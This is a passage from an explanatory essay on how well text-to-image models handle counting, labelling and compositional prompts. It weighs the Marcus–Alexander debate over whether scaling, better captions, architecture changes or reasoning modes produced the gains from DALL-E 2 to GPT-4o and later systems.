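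*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five commercial systems could draw the requested number of objects, from 1 to 100. The score is roughly one minus the relative error, so a picture with 15 objects instead of 20 scores 0.75. With one kind of object, no commercial system reached 0.75 on requests for up to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 on requests for 76 to 100.

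These scores probably make the systems look worse than they are. Many of the prompts also asked for blurry, cropped or merged objects, and the score gives only partial credit for an object that the detectors are unsure of. The images labelled as OpenAI's came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, before GPT-4o could generate images. Above 50 objects, even the people who checked the images often disagreed about the count. But the scores fall so steeply from small numbers to large ones that these problems are unlikely to explain all of the decline.

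*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tests stronger models, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, on prompts describing situations that contradict ordinary science. Models scored lower when they had to work out what the picture should show than when the prompt stated it outright. Closed models such as Google's and OpenAI's did better than open ones. Skill with ordinary scenes did not always carry over to counterfactual ones. Qwen-Image, a strong open model, often held up less well on the counterfactual prompts than models that had scored lower on the ordinary prompts.

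All these tests predate the model in OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which came out on 4 November.

### Misreading the prompt or failing to draw it

Marcus held that if a model could draw a scene once someone reworded the prompt, it had failed to understand the original wording. By the same reasoning, DALL-E 3 misunderstood negation. When Conwell and colleagues asked it for "something that is not a potato" and similar things, only 12.3% of judgments were favourable. The figure rose to 40.7% when they let ChatGPT rewrite the prompts first. In about 13% of its rewrites, ChatGPT simply named another object, such as an apple, which DALL-E 3 could certainly draw. Conwell and colleagues expected this kind of rewrite to work nearly every time.

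Other failures look more like drawing errors. In Davis's November 2024 test, ChatGPT described a rabbit as "now with four long ears", but the picture showed two. Marcus and Davis observed that the text matched the prompt but the image generator could not turn it into a correct picture. In July 2025, Davis complained that coffee would stream out of the holes in a cup that GPT-4o had drawn. ChatGPT agreed and proposed a cup with a solid inner liner, then drew one with no visible liner.

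Image models also tend to draw watches that show 10:10, the usual time in advertisements. The reader who had tried the horse and the cowboy asked ChatGPT for a watch showing 3:20 in SVG, a format that describes shapes in code. The hands were wrong but did not point to 10:10, and the accompanying text indicated that they were meant to show 3:20. Marcus had reported that ChatGPT, when asked for a tree on top of a monkey, kept drawing a tree that grew out of the monkey. The same reader defended ChatGPT because it wasn't clear to them what a satisfactory picture would look like.

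An image model could also miscount without misunderstanding the prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues imagine a model that places n objects at random in a picture with room for M separate objects. Two objects that land in the same place merge into one. The expected number lost is roughly n(n − 1)/2M while n is small compared with M. With 100 places, a request for 10 objects loses about 0.4 of an object on average, and a request for 50 loses about 10. Arranging the objects in a grid should prevent such collisions, and prompts that asked for a grid did score higher, at 0.45 against 0.32 for a random layout. But collisions can only make the count too low. Conwell and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 usually drew too many objects when asked for up to about 48, which collisions can't explain.

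Marcus's more recent examples are mostly about how things work. In 2026 ChatGPT's new image system produced a labelled bicycle that he thought impressive at first glance and better than earlier ones. But in *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, he noted that the large rear gear was labelled as a brake and that a spoke label pointed at empty space. He then asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and the system drew the rear derailleur inside the wheel. Marcus granted that the average person couldn't complete this task either. He had been setting tasks about bicycle parts since September 2022, so the standard wasn't new. Still, a person can understand the phrase "a tandem with panniers" without knowing where a derailleur goes.

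Labelling errors are harder to excuse. Gary Smith asked GPT-5 for a possum with five labelled body parts and got a reasonable possum with four labels wrong, including a nose label that pointed to a leg. The linguist Mark Liberman had the same trouble with a cat and a human hand. Yet GPT-5 did fairly well when Liberman uploaded an existing picture for it to label, which suggests that it could name the parts but couldn't match the names to their positions in its own drawings. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) reported that labelling still went "badly wrong" in August 2026. When a commenter asked how a psychology student would do on such a task, Liberman expected a very bad drawing with the right labels.

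## Did scaling produce the improvement?

Scale was one of several things that changed between DALL-E 2 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI has published too little to show how much of the improvement it caused. In developers' published experiments, larger language models, better captions and different designs each helped. Alexander had expected the improvement to come from a bigger version of much the same model, while Marcus thought such a model would still lack understanding. They argued about this in public for about a week in June 2022, mostly using language models as examples.

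### The exchange of June 2022

When Alexander explained the bet, he described a cycle. A company releases an impressive AI, and someone, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger pattern-matcher then does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted much of this history. He agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw "zero qualitative change". The newer models were better pattern-matchers because they had learned from more text how people string words together, but he thought they still had no cognitive model of the world, such as a grasp of what causes what. He cared much more about whether the general kind of failure came back than about whether a model still failed on the exact strings that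 he and Davis had tried. Their 2020 article had sorted GPT-3's failures into kinds such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he thought no model had solved any of them.

Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander had retested only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could detect improvements but not new mistakes. Suppose, as an extreme case, that two models are equally good and each has a random 50% chance of getting any prompt right. If one fails nine prompts, the other will get at least five of them right half the time, and at least seven about 9% of the time. Alexander had counted five to seven correct answers out of nine. GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, as Marcus granted, but Alexander's scores exaggerate the improvement. When Davis ran the full set of questions from the 2020 article, he found a much smaller difference between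 the older and newer versions of GPT-3. The newer version got some questions right that the older one had missed, but it also made new mistakes.

Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and it was basically the same architecture with more data. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he agreed that they would find many. He had only claimed that the next update would fix most of the particular problems people were complaining about.

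Their real disagreement was about what understanding is. Alexander thought that the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and builds up layers of abstraction to predict them better, until some of the layers look like logic. On this view, a model of the world is one of the deepest kinds of pattern-matching. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a world model. One child's score is weak evidence, but the example makes it harder to infer from a system's silly mistakes that it lacks some special faculty.

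Alexander also argued that the failures of small models are weak evidence about large ones. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, which he called the "irresponsible answer" because nobody knows how to do the calculation. On those figures, a system 100,000 times smaller than a brain could reason a little, and one 1,000 times smaller did noticeably better. He asked why some later GPT couldn't solve 100% of all reasoning problems if GPT-2 could solve 20% and GPT-3 could solve 40%.

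That is a good reply to the claim that scaling has already failed, but it gives little reason to think scaling will succeed. A curve that rises from 20% to 40% could go on to reach 100% or level off at 60%. Alexander put himself "close to 50-50" on whether his account of how world models arise is right.

### Five probabilities

Alexander ended with five predictions, three of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered each one. His preferred alternative was neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them.

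| Alexander's prediction | Probability | Marcus's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning will be significantly better than those of 2022, as Marcus himself will admit | 97% | Basically agreed |
| Before 2030, such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old | 66% | "Deep learning based" is too vague, since it could include hybrids |
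| AGI will descend in some important way from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" is too soft, since a half-symbolic system would also qualify |
| The same, and without a paradigm shift centred on deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems | 66% | Accepted the bet |
| The same, and without any further paradigm shift beyond the bare minimum needed to handle more than short text | 40% | Accepted the bet |

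Marcus put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and compared this with the 60% that Alexander's last figure implies. He put the chance that AI needs symbol manipulation at 80%, which he called more than double Alexander's 34%. Alexander's implied figure for symbols is actually somewhere between 24% and 34%, because his 66% also required AGI to descend from deep learning, and he gave a 10% chance that it wouldn't.

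Marcus also complained that Alexander had described him as saying GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. He said they were "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should consider alternatives. He also cited BIG-bench, a 442-author paper that tested language models. It found that performance on many tasks rose with size but that progress on others would need "new approaches, rather than scale alone". In *Open Thread 228*, Alexander changed the wording, compared their probabilities and ended the exchange.

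None of the five predictions is about images, so the image bet is only indirect evidence about the predictions. What we can learn from it about scaling depends on how the winning model differed from DALL-E 2.

### From DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3

DALL-E 2's trouble with binding came largely from its design. It was worse at binding than GLIDE, though it was no smaller. Its image network reused GLIDE's architecture, with the same 3.5 billion parameters, and Ramesh and colleagues added a separate network of about 1 billion parameters to produce the CLIP embedding. They also had the image network reconstruct existing pictures from their CLIP embeddings, and the reconstructions often mixed up which object had which colour. Since this test started from a picture, the errors can't all come from misreading a sentence.

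*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) supports that diagnosis. It turned Imagen and Stable Diffusion into classifiers by checking which description best helped the model remove noise from an image, and compared them with CLIP. CLIP could recognise a colour or a shape, but did no better than chance at telling which object had which. Stable Diffusion could match shapes with colours but failed on positions. Stable Diffusion's text encoder also came from CLIP, so its word-by-word output may preserve some information that CLIP's single summary of a sentence loses.

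Imagen provides the best published evidence that scaling produced the improvement. Google trained the image network without changing T5's parameters, and Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging the text encoder helped much more than enlarging the image network. This fits Alexander's guess that "a slightly better language model" would solve most of DALL-E 2's problems. But replacing CLIP with T5-XXL changed the kind of encoder and its training data as well as its size, so raters' preference for T5-XXL on DrawBench can't be credited to size alone.

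The published curves for encoder size use the CLIP score, which measures how closely CLIP's embedding of the picture matches its embedding of the caption. If CLIP is at chance on binding, its score can barely reflect whether the red cube is on top of the blue one. The curves are good evidence that larger encoders help in general, but much weaker evidence that they help with binding.

With DALL-E 3, OpenAI concentrated on the training data. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues argue that captions from the web leave out most of what a model needs to learn, such as where objects are and how many there are. One picture of a quilt with an iron on it came with the text "is he finished...just about!", from which a model can't learn much about the word "on". The researchers trained a captioning model to write detailed descriptions and applied it to every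 picture in the training set.

They tested this by training identical models on the same pictures with different captions. Each model saw about a billion training images, counting repeats. A model trained on 95% detailed machine-written captions scored slightly better on human-written captions than one trained only on the originals, and markedly better on detailed ones. Since size and design were the same, better data must have caused the gain. (The measure was again the CLIP score, with the same blind spot.)

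DALL-E 3 combined several changes. It was a "scaled-up version" of the model in that experiment, with other improvements that OpenAI mostly didn't describe. It used T5-XXL to read prompts, as Imagen had, and GPT-4 rewrote short prompts into long ones. For example, GPT-4 turned a DrawBench prompt about paying for "a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter" into a description of a customer holding a gigantic coin while the cashier hands over a tiny pizza. The image model then didn't have to infer the relation from a compressed phrase. Betker and colleagues thought such relations would be hard for a "(relatively) small image generation model to learn", but they didn't rule out that a larger one could learn them.

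On DrawBench, a version of GPT-4 that can read images accepted 49.0% of DALL-E 2's pictures and 70.4% of DALL-E 3's. With rewritten prompts, DALL-E 3's figure rose to 81.0% and DALL-E 2's only to 52.4%, so rewriting helped much more when the image model could use the longer description. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the grader did no better than chance on some kinds of prompt, including counting. Betker and colleagues also warn against attributing the gap between the two models to captions alone, since they lacked the time and computing power to test every change separately.

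DALL-E 3's mistakes are further evidence that captions matter. It was unreliable with "to the left of" and "underneath", and Betker and colleagues blame the captioning model, which was unreliable about where things were. That model received each picture as a CLIP embedding, so some of the information that DALL-E 2 lost may also have been missing from DALL-E 3's training captions. Betker and colleagues include a cartoon of a horse riding an astronaut among their examples of common failures. That prompt was already long and detailed, so rewriting prompts hadn't solved the problem.

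### GPT-4o and after

GPT-4o, which won the bet, was a different kind of model from DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, which used diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before it, as a language model does with words. It also says that the generator is built into GPT-4o and can draw on everything the model has learned. One model therefore handles both the conversation and the picture, whereas Imagen passed the output of a separate language model to its image network.

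GPT-4o was also trained differently. BGR's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o image generation to ChatGPT and Sora* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model learned from online images and text together, including how images relate to each other. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size or an experiment that varies size, data and design one at a time. GPT-4o may well have been far larger than DALL-E 3, and that may have been the main reason it did better, but the public evidence can't show this.

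Google's Parti, which passed two of the five prompts by Alexander's count in 2022, also drew images autoregressively, as GPT-4o does. Betker and colleagues credit Parti's developers with showing that such generators follow prompts better as they grow. Size therefore plausibly contributed to GPT-4o's success, though this doesn't establish how much.

The systems of 2026 can also reason before they draw. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (21 April 2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and tool use to image generation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the system first plans the composition and works out the spatial relations between elements, and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* adds that it can verify its outputs. Alexander had proposed a similar remedy for GPT-4o's trouble with long prompts.

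Thinking is hard to classify as either scale or design. The Decoder reports that the time spent reasoning depends on the selected mode, and more reasoning means more computation per picture. But using that computation to plan a picture changes how the system works. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) compares the modes only on safety, so it doesn't show whether thinking improves compositionality. It describes the training data in general terms and doesn't give the models' size or architecture.

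### How much counts as scaling?

Alexander's bet with Vitor can't isolate the effect of scale because its terms allowed any model, built in any way. Alexander separately predicted a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". DALL-E 3 was bigger, but it did not meet the terms of the bet, and it also differed from DALL-E 2 in having a different text encoder, new captions and a language model that rewrote its prompts.

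Alexander had loosened the claim by September 2022. When he thought Imagen had won, he called the result some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress are enough for compositionality gains". But Imagen wasn't a scaled-up DALL-E 2, so even a win would not have isolated the effect of scale. If "normal progress" includes new encoders, better captions and a switch from diffusion to autoregression, the history supports him well. That claim is much weaker than saying size alone would be enough, though, and much harder for any result to contradict.

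Marcus was criticizing a narrower hypothesis, which he called "scaling-über-alles," that AGI might arise from larger scale without fundamental new innovation. In Fortune (2025), a month before GPT-4o's image generator came out, he argued that "the pure scaling of data and compute" might be hitting a wall. A redesigned model's success doesn't refute either his criticism of that hypothesis or his argument in Fortune. But if every design change counts as a departure from pure scaling, no realistic result could refute them, because developers rarely enlarge a model without changing anything else.

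In 2022, Marcus said that one example of a paradigm shift would be a system that uses a large language model as only one component, alongside something like a memory for storing and looking up symbolic propositions. DALL-E 3 did use a language model as one component, since GPT-4 rewrote the prompts for a separate image model, but Betker and colleagues describe no such memory. OpenAI describes GPT-4o as a more unified system, which if anything moves away from separate components. The tool use in Images 2.0 is closer to what Marcus wanted, since he regarded search engines as hybrids of symbolic methods and deep learning, but it arrived ten months after the bet ended.

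In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander lists "chain of thought / test-time compute", meaning reasoning in steps before answering, as a major discovery alongside the transformer and modern deep learning. By that standard, the thinking mode of the newest image systems uses a major discovery that came after his 2022 prediction.

### Did explicit syntax help?

None of the developers' documents describes adding a parser, a step that recovers the prompt's grammatical tree. Marcus had criticised DALL-E 2 and Imagen for lacking one. Imagen and DALL-E 3 both encode prompts with T5, which takes a string as input. OpenAI has published too little about GPT-4o to rule out a parser, but nothing it has published suggests one. If GPT-4o uses grammatical structure, it most likely learned this from data.

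Researchers have tried supplying image models with information about a prompt's syntax. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tests FCA, a method that uses the prompt's grammar to control which part of the picture each adjective affects. Human raters judged that Stable Diffusion gave both objects in a picture the right colours 20.7% of the time. An earlier method that parses the prompt into phrases raised the figure to 21.2%, and FCA, combined with a syntax-based change to the CLIP embeddings, raised it to 22.2%.

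DeepFloyd IF, an open model that follows Imagen's design and uses T5-XXL, scored 35.6% without a parser. Changing the model gained about 15 points, ten times as much as adding syntax to Stable Diffusion. FCA helped DeepFloyd IF more than it helped Stable Diffusion, raising its score to 43.1% and reducing how often colours leaked onto the wrong things from 73.0% to 60.6%. Attend-and-Excite, which needs no parser and pushes the model to give every object in the prompt some attention, got both objects right most often, at 46.8%. However, its colours leaked about as often as plain Stable Diffusion's.

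Explicit syntax therefore helps, at least with colours, but other changes have helped as much or more. The test isn't quite fair to Marcus, because these methods add grammar to a model that learned to draw without it. A model trained from the start to build a picture from a sentence's structure might do better.

For models that still use CLIP, researchers disagree about the remedy. *StyleGAN-T* (2023) describes the same binding errors as in DALL-E 2 and suggests that a larger language model would likely fix them but make generation slower. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) reports that CLIP-based encoders still mix up which attribute belongs to which object when a prompt contains several. It proposes encoders that represent such combinations better, or extra modules for binding.
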